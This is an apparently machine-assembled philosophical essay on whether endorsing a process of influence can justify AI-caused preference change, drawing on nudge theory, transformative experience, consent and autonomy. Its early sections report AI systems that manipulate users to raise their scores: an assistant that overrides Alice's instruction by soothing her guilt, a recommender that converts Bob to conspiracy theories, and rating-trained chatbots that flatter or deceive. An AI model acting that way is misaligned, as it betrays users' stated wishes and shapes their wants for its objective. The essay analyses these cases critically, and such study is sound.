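# Endorsing a process of influence when its outcome cannot be foreseen

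## The problem that process endorsement is meant to solve

Process endorsement is a person's judgement, made in advance, that a way of being influenced is acceptable whatever preferences result. For example, someone may accept evidence, argument or new experience as influences on her without knowing where they will lead. The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence research because AI systems that talk to people, recommend things to them or teach them can change what those people want. Some of these changes are welcome and others are not, and people who design or judge such systems need a way to tell them apart. An obvious test is whether the person endorsed the change beforehand, but this is hard to apply when she could not have foreseen what she would come to want. Process endorsement is meant to solve this problem by having her judge the process of influence rather than its outcome.

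Preference change means a change in what a person wants or values, not just in her beliefs about how to get it. A commuter who switches from the tram to the bus because she learns that the bus is faster has changed a belief, but if she stops caring what time she gets to work, she has changed a preference. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) makes a related distinction between preference change and preference "update", in which a person unsure of her own tastes learns more about them, though he grants that the two can be difficult to separate. The distinction matters because, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, when preferences shift through drift, volition or transformation, the new ones are no better informed and no more rational than the old, so a system cannot treat them as what the person really wanted all along.

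### How a system gains by changing people

An optimizer is a system that chooses its actions because they score highly on some objective. If the score depends on how a person reacts, the system can raise it by finding things that suit her or by making her easier to suit. An objective that counts only her reactions rewards both equally.

A social media algorithm that maximizes the chance of a click does better with users whose clicks it can predict. Russell argues that it therefore gains by making people's tastes more predictable. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click.

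Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example involving satisfaction in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. But the assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than endlessly encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt, and she is truly satisfied. When she made the request, she might have found this outcome horrifying.

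Carroll and colleagues quantify the trade-off in a second toy case. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and he rates the first one a system shows him at minus 100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at plus 100. By the third, the total is higher than if the system had left him alone, so an optimizer that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, over three or more steps, does best by converting him.

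Approval works much the same way. Developers train many chatbots on ratings from people who judge each answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain flattery and deception in chatbots, because an air of authority or a convenient omission can win a rater over as well as a good answer can. Kanwal and Tran (2026) make the general point in *Constructive Alignment* that a standard based on satisfying people's expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that gets compliance by shaping their wants.

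These arguments are about incentives, and the measurements supporting them are more limited. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested their method for predicting such shifts on simulated users. Kanwal and Tran cite two field experiments. In a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people, changes to the information stream shifted the emotions users expressed. In a randomized study before the 2018 US election, people who lost access to Facebook followed less news, became less polarized and reported higher well-being. Both experiments are good evidence that platforms change people, but neither showed an optimizer learning to raise its score by changing them.

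Banning all influence would not solve the problem. Russell thinks any robot useful enough to have around is likely to affect its owner's preferences, and Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to use a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. Holding the system to the user's starting preferences can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who begins therapy endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that maximizes his initial preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later.

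So the test has to distinguish between changes, and knowing their causes may not be enough to do that. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, observe that some users like how content changes them. They conclude that a designer can tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones only by learning people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how those should change. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that led him to like mushrooms would cause a preference change that he wants.

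### Asking before, and asking after

The mushroom case passes the prior-endorsement test, under which a preference change is acceptable if the person judged beforehand that the resulting preference would be acceptable. Such a judgement about a particular result is called outcome endorsement. The test also sensibly rules out Alice's preference change, because her earlier self would have refused the result outright.

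Asking a person to endorse the outcome of an influence requires somebody to know that outcome in advance. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender which understood how an item would change a user could ask her, before showing it, whether she was comfortable with that change. The system would need an accurate forecast, and the user would need to understand what the forecast meant for her, which is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* uses falling in love for the first time as an example of an experience that teaches people something they could not have learned without it, and that can also reshape their core preferences. Someone who had never been in love could not properly weigh even a correct prediction of how it would change her. Arguments raise a different difficulty, because a person who knew exactly where an argument would take her, and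 why, would already have heard it.

If the earlier self has no view of the result, the test cannot be applied. A designer could treat the lack of a view as refusal, which would rule out most education, or as permission, which would allow almost anything.

Unlike the earlier self, the later self knows what the new preference is like, but her approval may be a product of the influence she is judging, as the contented Alice's may be. The same difficulty affects a condition that Kanwal and Tran call reflective endorsement, which measures how far a person, judging by her final preferences, would reject the path that led to them. They also list other conditions, including limits on manipulation, and those would have to rule out a system that shaped the final preferences so that she would accept the path.

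Policy scholars had already met this problem with nudges. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a default setting, that steers people while leaving all their options open. In their book *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote that their aim was to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Robert Sugden, in *Do People Really Want to Be Nudged Towards Healthy Lifestyles?* (2016), explains that the judge is the person being nudged, not the planner who designs the nudge.

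That leaves open whether she judges before or after the nudge. Sunstein (2017) raises this question in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* and finds that in many cases the timing makes no difference. Luke has heart disease and forgets his pills, so his doctor sends him text messages. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and gruesome pictures on the packet get him to stop. Both men favour the nudge before and after it. But Mary's preference depends on her default health plan. She prefers Bronze, which is cheap and covers less, if that is her default, and has no interest in switching, but she prefers Gold if her default is Gold. She will therefore agree that she is better off whichever default the planner picks.

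Sunstein accepts that in such cases the standard leaves several options open. He would choose among them by looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. He still thinks the standard is a useful constraint. For example, Gretchen's employer rearranges the cafeteria so that salad comes first, and she takes salad and likes it. If she had disliked it, the nudge would have failed the standard. The standard does constrain the employer, but it is a much weaker constraint on a system that can also change what Gretchen likes. Sunstein acknowledges this worry when he quotes the end of *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

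Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, extend the criticism to life-changing decisions. If an experience transforms the person who must judge it, she might be happy with her choice either way, so her judgement does not determine a single answer. They think comparing welfare directly might settle the matter, though they see serious questions about whether the two lives can be compared at all.

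Pettigrew (2023), responding to an earlier version of the argument in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes the fault to be worse than indecision. He describes someone who prefers to stay childless but who, on adopting a child, would form so strong a bond that the preference reversed. Suppose a government nudges this person into adopting. The new parent is glad afterwards, so the nudge passes, although it pushed them towards a goal they did not have and then gave them that goal. Both complaints apply to this case. There is no unique answer if we compare the two futures, because the person would be satisfied in either. If we consider only the nudge, it passes, which seems wrong.

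Asking at both times does not fix the standard either. Pettigrew imagines a second person who, before adopting, values a parent's life at 128 and a childless one at 120. After adopting, she values them at 12 and 8. The nudge passes both times because parenthood always ranks higher, yet it has moved her from a life she valued at 120 to one she values at 12. Pettigrew's remedy is to combine the values of the earlier and later selves into a weighted sum. But any test that includes the person's earlier answer brings back the first difficulty, since she may not yet know what she is answering about.

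### Endorsing the route

In process endorsement, the earlier self judges the process that will change her wants, which she can do without knowing the outcome. For example, she may have no idea what she will want after a year abroad but still have a considered view on whether it is a good way for her wants to change.

Russell suggests that machines could learn people's preferences about "preference change processes", as opposed to particular results. He argues that someone who says she wants to want less cake already prefers a future with less cake in it, but lacks the ability to act on that preference. This is often true, as he says, but the man who wishes he liked mushrooms looks like an exception, because he wants a taste he does not have. Russell's examples of acceptable processes are travelling among many cultures, belonging to a community that explores a wide range of moral traditions,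 and spending time alone to think. He compares them to running an experiment, because one expects to be better off for having done it without knowing how it will turn out. He calls such processes "preference-neutral", meaning that one does not expect them to push in any particular direction, though he admits that some people would dispute the description. Neutrality is not enough to recommend a process, since, as he notes, few people expect a blow to the head to improve their preferences.

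Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, hold that how a preference came about matters even when the person has no objection to the preference itself. They cite an objection to subliminal techniques, that someone changed by them cannot correctly understand why she wants what she wants. A person can therefore be glad of a preference but object to how she got it, or endorse a process that gave her a preference she would once have refused.

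Consent differs from endorsement. It is permission for another party to do something, and a person can endorse a process without having permitted anyone to run it.

An invented case, used throughout the later discussion, shows how these ideas fit together. Ruth has lived in a large city for twenty years and wonders whether to leave. She asks an AI assistant to show her good arguments and experiences relevant to the question, and tells it that she does not know what she will come to want. Over four months it sends her essays and figures on rents, puts her in touch with people who moved away and people who came back, and suggests that she spend two weeks in a small coastal town. By the end Ruth wants to leave. She has also come to care less about her career and the theatre, and more about quiet and knowing her neighbours. She is pleased with all this, but four months earlier she would have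 been dismayed by a description of the person she has become.

Ruth gave process endorsement, and by making the request she also gave consent. She did not give outcome endorsement, since she had no outcome in view. Her present approval is worth something, but she might have been just as pleased if the assistant's material had led her to stay. Her brother thinks that arguments and travel are excellent ways to change one's mind, but he would be furious to learn that an assistant had been arranging them for him unasked, so he endorses the process without having consented to it. A friend of hers ticked a box allowing personalized suggestions but thinks they are a poor way to form one's wants, so she has consented to a process she does not endorse.

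Ruth's request also didn't specify how the assistant should choose which essays she read and which returning movers she met, or when it should consider the matter finished. The assistant followed a selection rule that Ruth never saw. A selection rule determines which evidence, arguments or experiences a system presents, in what order, and when it stops.

Anyone judging whether the assistant treated Ruth acceptably would first have to ask about Ruth herself. Did she have good reason to start a process whose outcome she could not foresee? Does her endorsement at the start settle the matter, or do her views in the second month and now, when she wants to leave, also count? What exactly did she endorse when she asked for "good arguments and experiences", and could an engineer write that into the assistant's objective? The next questions are about how the assistant might have steered her while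 doing just what she asked. Could it have moved a careful reasoner merely by choosing which true facts to show her and in what order, by stopping on a day when she leaned towards the coast, or by booking the fortnight in June? How large have researchers found such effects to be in real conversations? What limits would have prevented them, and how could an outsider check that the limits held? And if all the answers were satisfactory, would Ruth's endorsement make the change in her acceptable?

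## Reasons to endorse a path whose end is unknown

When Ruth asked the assistant for arguments and experiences, she could not list the wants she might end up with, let alone put a value on each. This looks like a defect in her decision by the usual standard of rational choice, maximizing expected utility. Under that standard, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest total. Ruth could not do this calculation without the values, so a defender of process endorsement has to explain how she could still have good reason to go ahead.

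### Choosing in order to find out

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that one of life's largest decisions, whether to have a first child, has the same defect. Having a first child, like first love, is what she calls a transformative experience. Couples usually decide by asking what it would be like for them, but nobody can know that before having a child. Since the value of the outcome depends on what it is like, they cannot give it even a rough value. Expected utility needs a value for every outcome, so couples who decide this way cannot choose rationally, whether they choose to have a child or to stay childless.

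Paul supports the claim about what nobody can know with a thought experiment borrowed from Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has lived all her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour, but she learns something new when she first sees red. Before she leaves the room, she cannot tell whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. The standard rules for deciding under ignorance do not help her, because they compensate for missing probabilities, whereas Mary does not know how good or bad the outcomes would be for her. Under the cautious "maximin" rule, for example, she would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but she cannot compare the worst outcomes.

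Many critics reply that people can know more than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Elizabeth Harman's view that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. It also describes a case from Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa in which everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience that they cannot describe, so it seems rational to look. Paul answers that someone who looks because of other people's reports is not choosing by what the experience will be like for her, and that a decision about whom to become should rest on values she assigns herself. With this reply, Paul's argument shows only that people cannot decide by imagining the new life and valuing what they imagine. They could still decide in some other way.

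Reports from people who have already changed have their own weakness. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Paul imagines being invited to become a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, but the bite may have altered what they want. When Ruth talks to people who moved to the coast and stayed, she should consider that the move may have altered what they want too.

Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of what she calls revelation. A person deciding whether to become a parent asks whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become, rather than whether she would be happier. She can answer the first question with the preferences she already has.

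Someone who chooses on this basis is endorsing a process. She values finding out, and she will find out whether or not she likes the result, so she need not approve of any particular result beforehand. But almost any drastic change would also reveal something. If Ruth spent a year in a cult, for example, she would find out who she became there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Agnes Callard objects that valuing revelation for its own sake gives no way to value one discovery above another. It therefore cannot help a person choose between two options that would both transform her. *Choosing to be changed* adds that a decision based only on revelation ignores moral reasons and the person's practical identity, roughly her sense of who she is and what she is committed to. Someone who has a child purely out of curiosity, for instance, has not considered the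 child. So curiosity about herself can give Ruth a reason to change, but she needs some further reason to do it through evidence and travel.

### A dim view of the end

Callard's account of aspiration gives one reason to endorse such a path. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, an aspiring person works towards a value that she does not yet properly appreciate. A beginner who wants to become a wine connoisseur does not know what she is supposed to notice in the glass. But even an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" of what is good about wine gives her a provisional reason to keep tasting, which Callard calls a proleptic reason. Callard thinks parenthood is often similar, because many people think and learn about it for a long time beforehand, and the apparent leap is one moment in a longer change.

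People who already half value something have a reason to endorse one process over another, because a process can look like a good route to that thing. Half valuing it also helps them notice when a process has gone wrong. A wine student has a reason to stop if she finds after six lessons that she can recognize only the brand her teacher sells, because that is not what she came to learn.

But then the end is no longer unknown. Process endorsement, strictly defined, means accepting whatever preference results, whereas Callard's learner accepts only results in a certain direction. Ruth half valued living somewhere that suited her, and her new liking for quiet may well be part of that. Her loss of interest in the theatre is harder to explain this way. She was not aspiring to care less about it, and would have said so if asked in the first week.

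Probably no one endorses a process with no foresight at all. Suppose someone says she will accept wherever honest argument leads her, and then learns that nine in ten people who followed a particular course of arguments went on to abandon their children. She would probably want to skip the course, even if she found no fault in the arguments. Her endorsement depended on a forecast that this kind of process rarely ends terribly, which requires much less foresight than knowing which preference she will end up with.

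People can make such forecasts from similar cases if they choose the cases well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on work by Sarah Moss. Suppose half of the people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who might decline one cannot claim to know that her own chance is a half. Ruth faces the same problem with reading and travel. Both have a good record among people who came across their books in libraries and took their friends' advice about where to go, but that record may not apply to someone whose books and trips a machine picks one at a time.

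Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about "big decisions" before Paul did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a big decision changes the core of who a person is and cannot be undone. She doubts that anyone can make one rationally, in the sense of picking the best option, because it changes the beliefs and desires a person would use to rank the options. But she thinks people can still act reasonably by making the break with their old life smaller and keeping a way back. A couple unsure about marriage, for example, might live together first. By this standard, the assistant did well to suggest two weeks in the coastal town, since Ruth could go home afterwards.

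Small steps can also hide a large change. The encyclopedia gives the example of love. Having coffee with someone doesn't transform anyone, and neither does having dinner afterward, but decades later the couple may have changed in ways they could not have imagined. Ruth's four months of essays and conversations were also a series of small steps. She could have stopped at any point, but she never faced a big decision that might have prompted her to consider stopping.

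### Education, friendship and parenthood

Ordinary practice seems to support process endorsement too. People go to university, make friends and have children without first listing the preferences they would be willing to end up with, and nobody distrusts their later preferences for that reason. If they can reasonably do these things without foresight, perhaps Ruth can too when an AI system supplies the arguments and experiences.

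The claim about ordinary practice is broadly right, but education supports it less well than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people fight over who controls children's schooling because early experience shapes who those children become. It also cites Morton's (2021) observation that students may enter elite universities with no wish to protect the elite and leave as members of it, with an interest in protecting it. Someone who favours university education could still object to this change.

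The comparison with an AI system is the weaker part of the argument. People can do without a list of acceptable results partly because they assume that nobody is choosing each input for its effect on what they want. Teachers also select, order and adapt material, but a mathematics teacher mostly adapts it to what the student has understood, and her lesson can succeed whatever the student goes on to want. A baby changes its parents enormously without tracking how their values are changing. If a friend kept notes on which stories made you keener to leave your job, and then told you more of those, you would start to want some say over how the friendship was changing you.

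Russell warned that a recommender can gain by making people's tastes more predictable. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, describes how such a system could change the tastes of a sensible person. A viewer on a streaming service cannot compare thousands of films, so she reasonably accepts a suggestion that is good enough. Even if she enjoys it only moderately, the service may keep suggesting films of that type. Repeated exposure tends to make people like things more, so she may come to like them, which makes the service's prediction correct. Villiger bases this on psychological research about exposure and does not measure it on any actual service. The viewer in his example does nothing irrational, and the system can influence her because she is willing to settle for a decent suggestion, as most people are with a reading list.

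The analogy therefore works for an assistant that chooses material as a good librarian would, by its quality and relevance to the question. It fails to the extent that the assistant chooses material for its effect on what Ruth wants. Both assistants might send her the same excellent essay, so she could not tell them apart by reading it.

### Weighing the earlier and later selves

Pettigrew, by contrast, thinks the calculation can be done. In his earlier work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats changes in values as facts that people can gather evidence about. If 95% of new parents wished they were childless again, a prospective parent should think it 95% likely that she would too. She must then combine what she values now with what she would value later. Pettigrew compares her to someone choosing for a group whose members are her past, present and possible future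 selves. She gives each self a weight, multiplies that self's valuation of a life by its weight, and adds up the results.

He works this out for two people who are each considering adoption, in cases he calls Happy Parent and Unhappy Parent. Happy Parent currently values a childless life at 12 and a parent's life at 8, but after adopting would value the parent's life at 128. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter, the parent's life scores

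¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38.

The childless life scores 12, because this person's values would not change without a child. Unhappy Parent's valuation of a parent's life would fall from 128 to 12. With the same weights, parenthood scores 99 and staying childless scores 120.

Under Pettigrew's test, a nudge is legitimate if these combined scores favour it both before and after it happens. The test forbids nudging Unhappy Parent into adopting. With these weights, it allows nudging Happy Parent, although Pettigrew had presented that nudge as a case that the "as judged by themselves" standard wrongly approves. He justifies the approval on the grounds that it now comes from a weighting that the person makes both before and after the change.

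The verdict can depend on the weights. The table uses Pettigrew's valuations and shows the scores before adoption, first with his weights and then with two smaller weights for the future self.

| Weight of future self | Happy Parent: parent / childless | Unhappy Parent: parent / childless |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 38 / 12 | 99 / 120 |
| 1/20 | 14 / 12 | 122.2 / 120 |
| 1/50 | 10.4 / 12 | 125.7 / 120 |

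If the future self has a quarter of the weight, only Happy Parent should adopt. At a twentieth both should, and at a fiftieth only Unhappy Parent should. The verdict for Happy Parent changes at one thirtieth.

That threshold is low because the future self's valuation is so high, which matters a great deal if another party can influence the valuation. If a process made Happy Parent value the new life at 1,000, the future self would need only about 0.4% of the weight to determine the decision. A system that could create a strong enough attachment would pass at almost any weight above zero, much as Bob's recommender did best by converting him to conspiracy theories. Pettigrew lets people give no weight to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but this exception doesn't cover a harmless attachment such as loving the seaside.

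The numbers also have to be on a common scale, and it is unclear how to put them on one. Like temperature scales, utility scales have no natural zero or unit. Villiger therefore argues that comparing utilities between people requires two fixed points shared by both scales, and he doubts that such points exist. Paul raises a similar doubt about comparing one person's earlier and later selves. For example, dividing all of Happy Parent's later valuations by ten doesn't change the later self's preferences, but with Pettigrew's original weights the parent's life now scores 9.2, which reverses the verdict. Pettigrew has proposed a way to match the scales, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats whether it works as an open question.

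The method also requires a forecast of what Ruth will come to value, which she lacked. But Pettigrew is right that results matter when there is evidence about them. If a well-studied process usually left people valuing their lives at 12 instead of 120, it would be a poor choice even if every argument in it were honest.

### Whether an AI system could do the calculation

Villiger argues that an AI system could not make a transformative choice rational by forecasting its outcome, even though it could draw on far more accounts of parenthood or moving house than any person could read. He assumes that the system is unbiased and draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist.

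The system could try to infer people's preferences from their choices, but those people did not know what they were choosing either. It could instead study the person herself, through her messages, her posts and the number of baby videos she watches. To infer from these how much she would value being a parent, it would need to generalize from other people's values about parenthood, which she may not share, or from her own past values, which do not concern parenthood.

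This dilemma shows less than Villiger wants it to. Doctors also predict a patient's response to a drug by generalizing from other patients, and an accurate prediction is useful to her whoever supplied the data. Villiger then grants, for the sake of argument, that the predictions are accurate, but replies that the person would still be a stranger to the self she would become. He thinks a chatbot trained to imitate her as a parent would not help much, because she could learn at least as much from a real parent who used to be like her. Ruth had this kind of conversation with people who had moved.

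His final argument is stronger. Even with perfect forecasts, somebody has to decide how much weight to give the present self and the future one, and data can't settle that because it is a question about what ought to matter. Someone who had already chosen her weights, as Pettigrew recommends, could ask a machine to do the arithmetic. But Pettigrew accepts that people often haven't chosen any, and Ruth had probably never thought about it. An assistant that told her she would be better off on the coast would have had to choose the weights for her.

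Villiger thinks a chatbot can help more with what he calls hard choices, where neither option is better and the two are not equally good either. Someone torn between medicine and philosophy can commit to one by making a reason for it her own, such as wanting to be a person who takes responsibility for others. He thinks a chatbot can suggest such reasons, as long as she recognizes one as a reason and adopts it. If she simply does what the chatbot recommends, she has not acted on a reason at all. Ruth could use an assistant this way too, although it would still choose which reasons to show her.

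### From a reason to a permission

Ruth could therefore have had good reason to begin. She was curious about who she might become, she had a vague idea of a life that would suit her better, and reading and travel have a good record. These are reasons for her to undergo a change, but another party would need a separate justification for steering it.

Steering can even weaken Ruth's reasons for endorsing the process. If the assistant chose its material to make her love the coast, she largely discovered what the assistant could make of her. The good record of reading and travel came mostly from people whom nobody was steering this way. Aspiration leaves more room for a guide, because a wine student wants her teacher to lead her towards what she came to learn. That does not entitle the teacher to lead her anywhere else.

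Some philosophers derive a duty of restraint from the same considerations. Akhlaghi (2022, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) holds that people have a moral duty not to interfere when others choose transformative experiences to discover who they will become. Pettigrew considers a government that nudges someone into parenthood before she has decided how to weigh her present and future selves, when she would have decided against parenthood. He objects that a powerful actor has shaped a citizen's ends, as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. He does not object that she has lost autonomy, because nobody is the sole author of her own ends and she endorses the new ones on reflection. He would allow the nudge only with strong evidence that she would have chosen weights that favoured parenthood.

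Pettigrew writes about governments, though he suggests the objection may extend to any actor with very significant power over a person's life. An assistant that spent four months choosing most of what Ruth read about her future could come close to that description. Her request allowed it to show her arguments and experiences, but she had not asked it to decide where she should end up.

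## Whose endorsement counts, and when it must be given

Ruth approved of the process when she asked for it, and she is pleased with it now. If she had grown uneasy in the second month, anyone judging whether she endorsed the influence would have to decide which of these attitudes counts. They might also consider attitudes she never had, such as what she would have thought if she had seen how the assistant picked its essays. Writers on autonomy and on AI have defended four candidates: what a person judged beforehand, what she would have accepted if she had watched the change happening, what a wiser version of her would accept, and what she keeps accepting as the process goes on.

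### What she judged beforehand

Advance endorsement is process endorsement that the person actually gave before the influence began. Its main attraction is that the influence has not yet affected the standards the person uses to judge it. For example, the assistant did not cause any flaws in Ruth's standards in the first week.

Advance endorsement may justify even methods that look like the opposite of self-government. John Christman argues in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that, for any such method, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form her choices that way. He thinks she still governs herself, though by unconventional means. A mild example is a smoker who hires a hypnotist to put her off cigarettes.

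Most people start using a recommender without first judging its methods, so they have not endorsed those methods in advance. Someone who did judge them may later learn things about the process, or about herself, that she could not have known at the start.

### Whether an earlier yes can bind her

Ruth could have told the assistant in the first week to continue for four months whatever she said later, then asked it to stop in the second month. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, examines a physical version of this conflict. In a video that went viral in 2013, a woman named Jessica stands on a cliff, about to swing into a canyon on a rope, and repeatedly tells her boyfriend Clayton not to push her. He pushes her and laughs. Jessica later revealed that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she could not jump, and that she was glad he pushed her.

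Sun argues that Clayton still wronged Jessica, for two reasons. First, Jessica's consent was informed enough to be valid until she withdrew it, but not informed enough to be irrevocable. A woman who tries on a dress can learn everything about how it fits, but she isn't in a position to promise to wear it unaltered to a gala a year later, because she may change. Similarly, Jessica could have studied canyon swinging thoroughly without knowing how she would feel on the edge. Second, a person experiences the world through her body, so she keeps the right to protect it even when she is too frightened to choose autonomously.

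Tom Dougherty agrees that a refusal normally overrides earlier consent, but makes an exception when the person refusing is irrational or "out of her mind". If a patient agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then begs the surgeon to stop, Dougherty thinks the surgeon may carry on. Sun disagrees, and thinks that carrying on would violate the patient. She points out that if someone agrees to sex knowing she will be afraid, and then becomes too afraid to go through with it, a partner who carries on is committing rape.

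Their disagreement matters less for Ruth, because the influences on her would probably leave her calm. Dougherty imagines "Subtle Sirens", whose song permanently changes what Odysseus wants without driving him mad, so that he calmly orders his crew to untie him. Dougherty thinks the crew would wrong him by keeping him tied up. By the same reasoning, Ruth's request to stop would override her earlier instruction. But the crew can owe Odysseus his freedom even if the Sirens were wrong to change him.

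Sun limits her conclusions to high-stakes consent about the body, and accepts that people can irrevocably give away property. Her argument about bodily integrity therefore does not cover an assistant that sends essays. But her argument about information seems to apply, perhaps more strongly, because Ruth began the process expecting to change in ways she could not predict.

Sun also explains why it should be harder to give permission than to withdraw it. Acting on someone without her permission can seriously wrong her, whereas not acting when she has given permission usually does not. If Ruth asked the assistant to stop only because she was in a bad mood, stopping would do her little harm. Her later happiness would not excuse the assistant for carrying on. Sun illustrates this with a surgeon who repairs a patient's broken nose and also performs cosmetic work the patient had refused. The patient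 loves the result, but the surgeon has still wronged him.

The conflict is harder when someone wants protection from a future self. Sun discusses Derek Parfit's example of a young nobleman with socialist ideals who expects to inherit a fortune and grow more conservative. He signs a document that will give the inheritance to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it. In middle age he asks her to do so. Parfit thinks she may see herself as committed to two different people, and Sun concludes that the young man lacked full authority to bind the older one. An AI assistant holding such an instruction would face the wife's problem, but its own influence might also have made the man conservative. If so, his earlier instruction would seem to deserve more weight than if he had changed on his own.

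### What she would have accepted

People who never considered a process beforehand can still object to how they acquired a desire. Philosophers show why this history matters by imagining "psychological twins", two people with exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One twin developed them in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted them in the other. Weimer argues in *Beyond History* (2009) that only their histories can explain why one governs herself and the other does not.

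Christman's original account gives conditions for an acceptable history. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she paid attention to how the desire was developing and did not resist, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
2. her lack of resistance, whether actual or hypothetical, did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

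He uses "minimal rationality" to mean roughly that her beliefs do not plainly contradict each other and her preferences are not circular. He does not require her to have objectively good reasons for the desire, because that would separate autonomy from the judgements real people make.

This standard, counterfactual non-resistance, can apply to someone who has never thought about how a recommender works. It excludes changes that depend on preventing her from reflecting, and changes she would have resisted if she had noticed them.

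Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, objects that developing a desire autonomously is different from having it autonomously. In his example, an addiction specialist decides after careful reflection to make herself dependent on heroin to study the experience directly. She accepts the process, so the craving she develops can satisfy Christman's conditions. When she realizes that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought, she rationally decides to get rid of the craving but cannot. Mele concludes that she no longer governs herself in this respect. The case also counts against relying on advance endorsement, since she chose the process deliberately.

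Mele also observes that Christman requires a person to be rational only in reflecting on how her desire developed. She could meet that requirement and still be irrational about the desire now. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require present rationality as well. Mele himself adds that a person has a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge that she should.

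Weimer thinks Mele's test is still too weak. His character Beth is also an experimental heroin addict, but she has enough willpower to quit if she ever decided to. The drug has taken away her ability to consider whether to quit, because she thinks only about the last dose or the next one. She passes the test because she never judges that she should stop. Weimer would therefore also require that she be disposed and able to reconsider rationally when surprising evidence calls for it. This requirement allows for firm convictions. Martin Luther could hold his religious views autonomously even if he could not give them up, provided he could take in evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages he relied on.

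An assistant could put Ruth in a position like Beth's without any drug. If it left her so absorbed in coastal house listings that she never reconsidered the move, her freedom to change her mind would be worth little.

The hypothetical part of Christman's standard is also a problem. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele, he concedes that irrelevant accidents could affect what a person would have done if she had reflected. He also accepts that someone can love being able to play the piano but hate how her crotchety teacher taught her.

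When a change is gradual, whether Ruth would have accepted it also depends on when we imagine her noticing it. In the first week, she might have resisted losing her interest in the theatre. By the third month she already cared less about it, and might have let the rest go. A developer who had to guess what she would have accepted could choose whichever time gave the answer they wanted.

Christman later adopted a different hypothetical test, under which a desire is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after sustained critical reflection on how she came to have it. Weimer replies that a person's present mind determines how she would react, so the test cannot easily distinguish the psychological twins. Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, stresses that endorsement does not count under conditions that effectively prevent reflection.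 This rules out crude brainwashing, but an influence could change the values a person reflects with while leaving her fully able to reflect.

### What a wiser self would accept

Another way to deal with an ignorant or confused judge is to ask what a better version of that judge would want. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the early AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky generalizes this into a goal for a superintelligent AI, which would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together, and then act where those wishes agreed.

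Yudkowsky was proposing a goal for the AI rather than a test of preference change. But a developer who defends an influence by saying "she would approve if she understood" makes a similar appeal. This works only if someone can predict what the wiser self would think, and if that self still has some authority over the actual person.

Yudkowsky names three ways the prediction can go wrong. "Spread" means that a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable or random, and "muddle" means that they contradict each other. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain those wishes to her as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree after an explanation. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find them incomprehensible.

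Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should extrapolate the friend's wishes only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering. Yudkowsky would let a superintelligence extrapolate further, but he wants it to be cautious about a distant self's "yes" and listen carefully for its "no". His example is far-future selves who value cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand. Their approval would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason not to destroy existing cheesecake. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents the proposal as suitable only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target.

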